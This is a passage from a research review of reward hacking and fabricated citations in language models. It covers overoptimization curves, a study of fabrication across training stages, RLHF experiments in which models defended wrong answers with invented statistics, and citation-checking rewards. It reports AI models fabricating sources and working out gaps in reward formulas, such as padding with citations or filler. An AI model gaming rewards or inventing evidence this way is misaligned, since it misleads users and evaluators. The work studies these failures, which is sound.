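Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far a developer can push a flawed measure. They used a large reward model in place of people, so its scores counted as true quality, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimized answers for a smaller model's score, true quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed this curve:

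true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d is how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the training strength used earlier). Quality peaks at d = α/2β.

In the best-of-n calculation above, quality keeps rising with n instead of peaking. Gao and colleagues note that independent, bell-shaped errors could never make quality fall, and they attribute the fall they saw mainly to the extremal form. But their experiment can't show the effect of cues that fool people. If the large reward model gave higher scores to answers with needless jargon, the experiment counted the jargon as quality.

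The distribution of scoring errors also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that selecting for higher scores remains useful for a long time when errors follow a bell curve, but can become useless or harmful when extreme errors are more common. With b = 0.5, scores in the toy model have a correlation of about 0.9 with quality. If errors were extreme at that correlation, the paper's rule of thumb would be to select no more strictly than the top 49%, whereas picking the best of 16 selects about the top 6%. Authority cues might cause such errors if a few answers with very many references got extremely high scores.

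Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁ be the average score that a way of answering gets from the judge, and J₂ its average true quality. The two measures are "hackable" if there are two ways of answering, π and π′, such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the quality. One example is the model that went from splitting its effort evenly to putting 14% of it into quality.

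Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, a plan that scores higher than another is never worse. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. This suggests that a judge can safely overlook small things, as long as together they matter no more than what the judge sees.

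But that safety depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can also choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, two measures are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Language models choose their words at random, so almost any imperfect judge is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean training will find the harmful switch.

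*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a measure correlates with true quality in a model's ordinary behavior, but optimizing the measure leaves quality lower than before. Best-of-n sampling in the toy model is therefore not reward hacking, because even a badly biased judge picks better answers than average. The shift in effort counts as reward hacking if the judge's scores correlated with quality in the earlier answers.

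In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' idea to invented references. Naboulsi does not claim that models deceive strategically, and leaves open whether rewards cause the fabrication.

### When the argument fails

A cue does less damage if its benefit levels off. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, five citations raised trust no more than one did. A model trained on ratings from judges like these would be rewarded for adding one citation but not for adding more, so training could still mostly improve quality. Once all 16 candidates have a citation, it can't affect which one wins and the judge chooses on quality again, although readers can no longer treat a citation as a sign of quality.

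Judges may also dislike the cue. In the reward-model experiments, people rejected most of the needlessly technical answers. A negative b makes jargon rarer, but it also lowers the quality of the chosen answer, because the judge is still choosing partly on something irrelevant. At b = −0.5, the answer the judge picks from 16 has a quality of 1.58, the same as at b = 0.5.

Training may teach a model to use jargon even if judges dislike it on average. Shapira and colleagues show that strong training depends heavily on the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose jargon lowers the scores of nine in ten answers by one point but raises the tenth by three, perhaps because it hides a gap in a circular explanation. The average effect is a loss of 0.6 points. Under their formula, mild training (β = 0.1) makes jargon rarer, but stronger training (β = 1) makes it more common, mainly in the answers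 where it hides a gap.

The argument is also weaker for cues that tend to accompany real quality. If a judge with b = 1 picks the best of 16 answers, the chosen answer's expected quality is 1.25 when the cue and quality are uncorrelated, 1.53 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.88 when it is −0.5. Looking for sources may improve an answer, so rewarding citations could be useful if finding real ones were the easiest way to get the reward.

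Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a grading scheme can encourage real effort rather than gaming. In their example, a student can study, which raises both test and homework scores, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework, each of which raises only one score. Suppose an hour of studying adds two units to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds three units to one. Cheating or copying is the faster way to raise a single score, but matching an hour of study takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who balances the two grades properly can therefore get the student to study. If cheating and copying added five units an hour, matching an hour of study would take only 48 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could make the student only study.

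This limits Wang and Huang's result, which assumes that effort on one aspect of an answer doesn't improve the others. Reading a source can improve an answer's accuracy, detail and citations at once, so a judge who looks at all of these makes faking harder. But a language model can produce plausible details and references with very little computation, which makes it more like the student who gains five units an hour.

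Checking discourages invented citations by making them riskier, as long as the model can't predict who will check, and by making quality easier to see. In the effort calculation, raising *a* from 0.2 back to 1 raises the share of effort that goes to quality from 14% back to 80%, even if the judge likes citations just as much.

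## Is there evidence that training has already had this effect?

There is some evidence, but it doesn't yet connect judges' ratings to invented citations. Finished chatbots invent citations much more often than the base models they're built from. Separately, when researchers selected a model's replies for persuasiveness, the replies contained more factual claims, but a smaller share of those claims were accurate. None of these studies both varied the training reward and counted invented citations.

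### Inability or incentive?

A model may invent a reference because it can't recall a real one, or because training rewarded inventing one more than saying "I don't know." Both can be true of the same reference, because a model that can't recall a real one could still say so, and the reward explains why it didn't.

Kalai and colleagues think both matter. In their account, a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will inevitably produce some false ones, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" then keep the habit alive. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong one cost k points, guessing would pay only when the probability p of being right was high enough:

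p > k / (1 + k)

With a three-point penalty for wrong answers, a model would have to be more than 75% sure to gain by answering. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the tests that dominate public leaderboards. They don't think adding more tests for hallucination (confident false statements) would help much, since the main tests would still reward guessing.

Their argument concerns tests with an answer key. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends it to judges' ratings, arguing that because people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, a plausible fabrication is rated higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats human feedback as a cause of hallucination, separate from test scoring and from the limit established by a 2024 proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. The proof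 shows that some errors are unavoidable, but those errors need not be invented citations. This work gives reasons to expect ratings to encourage invented citations, but doesn't measure whether they do.

### Three kinds of question

Naboulsi tried to separate inability from incentive in a preregistered study from November 2026. It used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine, with 100 of each of these types in each field:

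- Known-real questions ask about works that exist and that many others cite, such as scientific papers with at least 1,000 citations.
- Obscure-but-real questions ask about works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorized them.
- Unanswerable questions ask about works that don't exist. Naboulsi searched several databases for similar titles and rejected any question that came close to a real work.

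A model can't recall the right citation for either an obscure question or an unanswerable one. Naboulsi reasoned that models should behave about the same on both if they fabricated citations only because of this inability, but differently if incentive mattered, because the honest answer depends on whether a real source exists. Naboulsi predicted that training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

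One weakness in the reasoning is that a model that can't recall an obscure paper may also be unable to tell that the paper exists. It then can't treat obscure papers differently from nonexistent ones, whatever its incentives. The planned test also compared the obscure questions with the known-real ones, which models know far more about, so a steeper rise on the obscure questions could also have come from inability.

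The main analysis covered twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model from different points in its training. They came from three families of open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.1 trained with a public recipe called Tülu 3, and OLMo 2. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and three post-trained versions. The first had learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning, the second had also trained on preference data, and the third was the final release.

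Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for 43,200 answers in total. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if any of its citations was, and as not fabricated if it had no citations.

### What changed during training

On obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. It also rose steeply on the other two types of question.

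This is partly because base models seldom cite anything. Depending on the model family, between 5% and 21% of their answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases. A model that cites nothing can't fabricate a citation, so the low starting figure for fabrication isn't a sign of honesty.

Most of the rise in fabrication came before these models trained on any judge's choices, which is a problem for the idea that ratings caused it. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the odds of fabrication to about 10 times those of the base models. Training on preference data raised them to about 17 times, and the last stage added nothing. Imitation could have caused the early rise. If the example answers cite works that a model never memorized, the model learns to write a citation whether or not it knows one. Ratings may still have contributed indirectly, if some of the example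 answers came from other models trained on ratings.

The study did not find the predicted concentration of fabrication on obscure questions. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew by a factor 1.09 times as large on obscure questions as on known-real ones, a difference that is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). This first result was hard to interpret because Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints instead of the planned 23, which left the study only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

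Naboulsi noticed the shortfall after seeing the result, then added three of the planned checkpoints under a rule fixed before those checkpoints had answered any questions. This raised the chance of detection to 83%, or 69% at the strictest threshold the plan could require. The ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. This is fairly good evidence that training doesn't raise fabrication more on obscure questions than on others. Fabrication on obscure questions still rose overall, from 8.1% to 44.8%.

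Fabrication rose more slowly on unanswerable questions than on the other two types. The incentive account predicts this difference between obscure and unanswerable questions. But fabrication on unanswerable questions was high from the start, so it may have risen more slowly only because it had less room to grow.

### What happens when a user asks for citations

The clearest result came from changing the prompt and leaving the models alone. One prompt was just the question. Another added a request for at least two academic citations. These are the estimated shares of fabricated answers for the original twelve checkpoints:

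| Checkpoints | Question alone | Citations requested | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and the pattern held in all three fields. Since each model's weights stayed the same, the request must have caused the change.

Asking for citations might also make answers longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. Naboulsi tested this with a prompt that asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and didn't mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of those answers, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. Length therefore explains only a small part of the rise.

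The number of citations explains more of the difference between base and post-trained models. Post-trained models cite more when asked, and one bad citation makes an answer count as fabricated. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio between the two groups fell from 6.75 to 2.28 after Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations.

When asked for citations, the base models mostly gave none, so their improvement is less impressive than it looks. The fabrication rate of a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. With this model included, the base models' average hardly changed, and the 47.8-point difference shrank to 41.5 points.

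Instruction-following could explain these results even if training never rewarded fabrication. A model that has learned to do what users ask will supply two citations on request, even if it has to make them up. The length prompt can't rule this out, because asking for citations is itself an instruction. Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven."

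The two explanations overlap, because developers teach models to follow instructions partly by training them on ratings. A judge who rewards requested citations without looking them up also rewards invented ones. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change what the judge rewards.

Inability can't explain everything either. With the fourth prompt, which stated that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9% of answers across all twelve checkpoints contained citations, compared with 67.7% for the question alone. The prompt didn't change what the models had learned, so how often they cite must also depend on something else. But they may have left out real references as well as invented ones.

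### A scorer that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also tested whether a judge that never checks sources would prefer the post-trained models. As a stand-in for this judge, Naboulsi used a simple scoring program with four features: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how often they included plausible author names, and how often they included plausible journals or courts. Naboulsi trained the program on 14,400 Tülu and Llama answers, half from base models and half from final releases. It then scored the final release's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers.

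The 86% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program apparently learned to recognize post-trained answers rather than to predict what people like. The figure mostly shows that citations distinguish the two kinds of answer in another family too. Still, rewarding answers for having citations would favor the models that fabricate more. Real judges don't all reward more citations. In the SciArena votes, for example, researchers preferred answers with fewer citations when the citations were equally diverse.

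When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the program rewarded quantity and that a plausible appearance added almost nothing. The first conclusion is sound, but the second rests on very little data. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The program chose the final release in 38 of the other 48. Those 48 pairs are too few to show how much appearance matters, but the result hardly suggests that appearance is unimportant.

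### Can the model's internal states tell real citations from fake ones?

If nothing inside a model distinguished a real citation from a fabricated one, training could only teach it to cite more or less often. Naboulsi looked for such a difference with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random fabricated citation above a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

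The first probe, trained to separate true statements from false ones, did that very well (0.947) but was useless on citations (0.434). A second probe was trained on the citations themselves and scored 0.886 on citations from questions not used in its training. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this result. On the obscure and unanswerable questions, the second probe scored 0.895, while a probe trained to detect difficulty scored 0.530.

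The activations therefore carry some information about which citations are real. This fits research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, in which larger models could judge their own uncertainty reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that the model recognizes fake citations. The probe may also have partly learned to recognize the field, since legal citations look different from medical ones and were more often real in the study's data. Naboulsi had planned to use the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model but only had the resources to run the experiment on a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter one.

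### How reliable are the measurements?

Naboulsi looked up each citation in several databases, then had an AI judge search the web for those the databases couldn't confirm. Naboulsi alone labeled the citations used to check this process, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. In a sample of 150, the AI judge was right about 48 of the 60 citations it called fabricated. The databases were wrong more often, as 8 of 20 citations they had confirmed were fabricated.

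Naboulsi had the AI judge recheck most of the database-confirmed citations, and the figures above include those corrections. Without them, the main effects are smaller but in the same direction. For example, the difference between asking for citations and asking for length falls from 28 points to 13.

The AI judge also changed partway through. It classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then about half of the remaining 15,480, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi couldn't find the cause. A stricter judge would distort the comparisons only if it treated some models or prompts differently from others. There was no sign of this across the stages of training (p = .83). The results for prompts were mixed, and in the one test that found a difference, it came from the prompt that allowed uncertainty.

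The comparisons between models and prompts are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute rates. The comparisons apply only to open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, because Naboulsi tested a closed model only in an exploratory pilot.

### An earlier experiment with human evaluators

Before Naboulsi, the main evidence came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a small model wrote a program to solve a problem.

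For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training, with a bonus for being right. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

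| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the answers were hardly more often correct. Evaluators spent as long as before or slightly longer, so the rise wasn't due to carelessness.

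Authority cues seem to have contributed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with quotations that named researchers and gave precise sums, such as an annual gain of $16 billion to the US economy. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. An evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers. But Wen and colleagues didn't count how often any of this happened, so we can't tell from their study whether training made invented evidence more common.

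They also ran a control that Naboulsi's study lacks, in which they retrained the models and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The model in training was given too little of the passage to work out the answer to about 87% of the questions. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

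They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't rerun the other reading reward or repeat the tests with human evaluators. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but didn't retrain those models.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But they hadn't mentioned this in the paper, and had presented the setup as ordinary training. The criticism greatly weakens the claim that standard training misleads people by default, but not the narrower claim that training can make wrong answers more convincing when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check. Many people who ask a chatbot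 for sources and don't open them are in a similar position to that judge.

The critics' results don't fully rule out the original effect either. The critics looked for cases where the reward rose and accuracy fell. A model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same would not have counted, but it could still have fooled more people.

### Selecting replies that change people's minds

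Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a reward based directly on people's reactions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults either discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models or were in a comparison group. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and afterwards. The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations and used an AI model to rate their accuracy. Its ratings were similar to those professional fact-checkers would give.

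Conversations with more claims persuaded people more. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, and moved opinions 27% more than just telling it to be persuasive. With this strategy, a 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other strategies, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

The researchers also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. A language model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the best-of-n method from the earlier calculation. With open-weight Llama models, it had these average effects:

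- The conversations moved opinions by 2.3 percentage points more.
- They contained 1.15 more factual claims.
- The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the same models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, without a reward model. This did not significantly increase persuasion, and it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. So the loss of accuracy came from selecting for persuasion rather than from extra training on persuasive material.

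False claims don't appear to have been more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The reward favored detail, and some of the added detail was wrong. Naboulsi found something similar with the simple scoring program, which mostly favored answers with more citations.

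This selection reduced accuracy slightly, but combining methods could reduce it much more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

Factual detail isn't necessarily a false signal here, because people should change their minds when they hear good evidence, and 81% of all the claims were accurate. The participants were also judging political positions rather than the quality of answers, so people giving ordinary ratings might reward detail less, or differently.

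Commercial training may have had a similar effect. The 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than a 2024 version did, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. But the details of OpenAI's training aren't public, so we can't tell from this comparison whether ratings were responsible.

### Which study comes closest?

This table ranks the studies by how directly they show that a reward caused a model to use an authority cue:

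| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Whether a reward model chose the replies | Number and accuracy of factual claims | Citations and ordinary ratings |
| Wen and colleagues | Training and the reward | How often people accepted wrong answers | A count of invented evidence |
| Naboulsi | Stage of training and the prompt | Fabricated citations | Any change to the reward |
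| Kalai and colleagues | Nothing, since the argument is theoretical | Nothing | An experiment |

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they changed only how replies were chosen, then counted the resulting claims. However, they selected among replies a model could already write, whereas ordinary training changes what the model writes. Wen and colleagues did change the models through training, but their evidence is weaker because their reading task has been criticized and they provide no comparable count. Naboulsi measured by far the most relevant cue but compared finished checkpoints, so the effect of the reward can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed during training.

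### An experiment that would settle it

Naboulsi suggests changing the reward itself as the next step. Researchers could start with one model that already follows instructions and sometimes cites sources, make many copies, and train them all on the same questions for the same length of time. None of the questions should ask for citations, so that citing a source never counts as following an instruction. The copies would differ only in how a judge scores their answers:

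1. The judge sees the citations but can't look them up.
2. The researchers remove all citations before the judge sees the answer, so they can't affect the score.
3. The judge sees the citations, and the researchers take points off for any that are invented.

Each version needs several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can turn out differently. Each trained model would then answer Naboulsi's three types of question, with and without a request for sources. The researchers should report two separate figures, how often the models cite sources and what share of the citations are fake, and at least two people should label a sample independently. Since most of the rise in Naboulsi's data came from supervised fine-tuning, a second experiment should vary whether the example answers cite works the model already knows.

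If the first group invented more citations than the second, rewarding citations would be the cause, since nothing else differed. If all three groups invented them equally often, the habit would probably come from earlier training, and judges' ratings would have little effect on it. The third group would help show whether models invent references because of the reward or because they can't tell real ones from fake ones. If it cited as often as the first group but invented far fewer references, the models could tell the difference well enough to avoid fakes when penalized for them. If it still invented them at the same rate despite the penalty, inability would be the better explanation.

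## Can rewards that check the sources keep citations honest?

Developers can discourage invented references by rewarding a model only for citations that hold up when checked against their sources. Such rewards work well against fabricated citations, because a program can tell whether a source is real. They are weaker against unsupported citations, which seem to be the bigger problem in AI systems that search the web. To catch these, an AI judge has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and the judge can be wrong.

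### How often citations fail now

A citation can fail because the link is dead, because the work doesn't exist, or because the page doesn't back the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and then write a report with citations. The agents worked on 130 research questions. For each citation, the researchers checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. AI judges made the last two checks, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate the fact check. These are the results for six of the models:

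| Model | Links that worked | Pages on the right topic | Claims the page supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For most of these models, about half of the claims lacked support, though newer models may do better. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right topic will usually still feel reassured.

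Invented web addresses usually lead nowhere, so the dead links also give a rough upper limit of 6% on fabricated citations for the models in the table. Some dead links are real pages that are behind a paywall or have since been removed. Fabrication may be more common in other settings. Onweller and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, on invented references in scientific writing, that reported rates of 11–57% for commercial models.

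The figures for unsupported claims are probably somewhat too high. When a passage ended with a single citation, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The links still worked and the pages were relevant more than 92% of the time. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many pages. If so, a long list of relevant sources can be a false signal of quality even when every source is real.

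Commercial research tools have similar trouble with scientific questions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for citation precision (roughly, the share of citations that bear on their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims with adequate support). OpenAI Deep Research scored 77.4% for precision and 43.1% for recall, and Perplexity Deep Research scored 47.3% and 37.6%.

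### How a source-checking reward works

Zhu and colleagues trained a research agent called DeepRubric with a reward for good citations. They adapted the reward from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, who had trained a similar agent. Both agents started from the same small open-weight model. Every passage an agent retrieves gets a label, and the agent has to attach these labels to the claims in its answer. The scoring then goes like this:

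1. A program splits the answer into claims and finds the passages that each claim cites.
2. An AI judge scores how well the passages support the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, it scores 0 when the judge thinks it needs one and 1 when it doesn't. This score is the claim's recall, r.
3. The judge decides whether the passages are relevant to the claim, giving 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. Uncited claims get 1. This score is the claim's precision, p.
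4. The program combines the two scores as F1 = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0, and averages F1 over all the claims.

DeepRubric's citation reward is then:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

format score = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

The letters stand for:

- v, the share of the cited labels that belong to passages the agent really retrieved;
- m, the share of cited claims that are more than a fragment, meaning at least four words or similar units and 18 characters;
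- d, how well the citations spread across the answer, from 0 to 1, based on the range they cover, how even the gaps are and how close their average position is to the middle;
- n, the number of different valid sources divided by six, up to a maximum of 1.

DR Tulu uses the same 0.6 and 0.4, but its format score is just v. In DeepRubric, the citation reward makes up a fifth of the total. Half of the total comes from a rubric, a list of things a good report on the question should contain, which an AI judge checks one by one. The rest rewards correct formatting and enough searching.

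### One answer, scored seven ways

Suppose an agent retrieves ten passages and writes four factual claims, each citing a different passage. The passages fully support three of the claims and partly support the fourth. The fourth claim's F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, so the average F1 for the four claims is 0.92. All the labels are valid and the citations are well spread, so v, m and d are 1. With four sources, n is 0.67, and the format score is 0.93. The citation reward is therefore 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.92.

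The table compares this honest answer with six variations, keeping d at 1 for simplicity:

| Version of the answer | Average F1 | Format score | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| All four citations invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten passages cited for every claim | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fourth claim left out | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Fourth claim cites an irrelevant passage | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
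| Fourth claim has no citation | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Fourth claim cites an invented source | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The reward catches invented references easily. An answer that invents all four references loses the whole reward, and one that invents only the fourth scores 0.09 less than one that leaves that claim uncited. Catching them doesn't depend much on the AI judge, because a program can check whether a label is on the list of retrieved passages.

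Citing everything goes unpunished. The judge looks at all of a claim's passages together, so nine useless ones don't cancel the one that supports the claim, and the extra sources raise n. If the program counts each source only where it first appears, d would fall, but even with d at 0 the answer would score 0.91. Under DR Tulu's simpler formula, the honest answer and the padded one both score 0.95. (DeepRubric's paper is a little unclear here. A caption describes the judge as checking each cited passage for relevance, but the formula gives each claim a single mark.)

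The reward also doesn't deter unsupported citations. As in the earlier calculation, checks deter a bad citation only if getting caught lowers the reward, but an agent that cites an irrelevant passage scores no worse than if it had left the claim uncited. A factual claim with no citation already gets an F1 of 0, so a bad citation can't lower it, and the extra source adds about 0.01 through n. If the judge wrongly accepts the passage as full support, the gain is about 0.16. Leaving the claim out would score almost as well, but the rubric may require the claim, and the rubric counts for more than the citations. A developer could fix this by scoring an unsupported citation below a missing one.

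Filler also raises the reward slightly, because a sentence that needs no citation gets full marks. Adding four transitional sentences to the honest answer would raise its reward from 0.92 to 0.95.

DeepRubric's separate formatting reward has a related flaw. It gives 0.04 points of the total to any answer with citations in the text, apparently even if they are invalid. An agent that would otherwise cite nothing could gain slightly by inventing references, although it would gain far more by citing real ones.

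### A penalty for citing everything

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a penalty meant to stop an agent from citing every document it retrieves. The agent answers questions that take several steps to look up on Wikipedia. One question is what happened to the Curonians (a Baltic people) who lived where Erich Zakowski was born. The agent has to find that Zakowski was born in East Prussia, and then that the Soviet Union expelled the Curonians who had stayed there.

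An AI judge receives a list of the facts needed for the answer and scores the citations on coverage and redundancy. Coverage is the share of those facts that the cited documents contain. Redundancy is 0 if none of the citations are irrelevant or repetitive, 0.25 if under a quarter are, 0.5 if up to half are, and 1 if most are.

The agent writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes the ones with the highest combined score more likely:

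combined score = 2 × W(outcome) + 3 × W(coverage) − 1 × W(redundancy)

The outcome is the reward for a correct answer. W rescales each score across the 16 answers by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose four of ten retrieved documents are useful. An answer that cites all ten gets the maximum redundancy score because it includes all six irrelevant ones. If all 16 answers cover the same facts and have the same outcome, they differ only in redundancy, so answers that cite fewer irrelevant documents rank above one that cites everything.

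The result can reverse when the agent isn't sure which documents matter. Suppose half the answers cite everything and half cite selectively, with the same outcomes, but the first half covers slightly more of the needed facts. The rescaling turns even a tiny difference in coverage into +1 for the first half and −1 for the second. Citing everything then scores 3 − 1 = 2, while citing selectively scores −3 + 1 = −2. An answer that cited all the useful documents and nothing else would score higher than both, but the agent has to write such an answer before training can reinforce it.

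Zhang and colleagues also reward the agent for replying "not enough information," which gives it an alternative to making something up. The reward is larger on questions the agent usually gets wrong. When they trained an agent that had first learned from examples, the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. But when they skipped the examples and gave a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the agent declined to answer 99.9% of the questions.

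Their main experiments vary the reward for abstaining and measure the answers, so they don't show whether the redundancy penalty improved the citations.

### Did citations improve?

Citations improved in both research agents. On the scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised DeepRubric's citation precision from 83.9% to 91.5% and its recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. Shao and colleagues report larger gains for DR Tulu, of 25.2 points in precision and 20.0 in recall, from a lower starting point. The benchmark uses a different AI judge from the ones in training, so the agents hadn't just learned what one judge rewards, though different judges may still miss the same errors. DeepRubric's recall of 72.2% also means over a quarter of its claims still lacked adequate support.

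Both teams trained on several rewards at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues split one training run in two and used the citation reward in only one branch, and the branches performed about equally well overall.

The later part of DR Tulu's training suggests that the reward does matter for citations. The researchers switched it off after 650 steps because citation quality had leveled off and the checks were slowing training badly. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality was dropping. Zhu and colleagues' figures appear to show the start of the drop. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, DR Tulu's citation precision fell from 90.6% to 88.6% and its recall from 76.1% to 73.7%, while its score for covering the required content rose from 84.8% to 89.6%. Checking citations only early in training may not be enough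 if other rewards keep changing how the model writes.

### Mistakes by the checker

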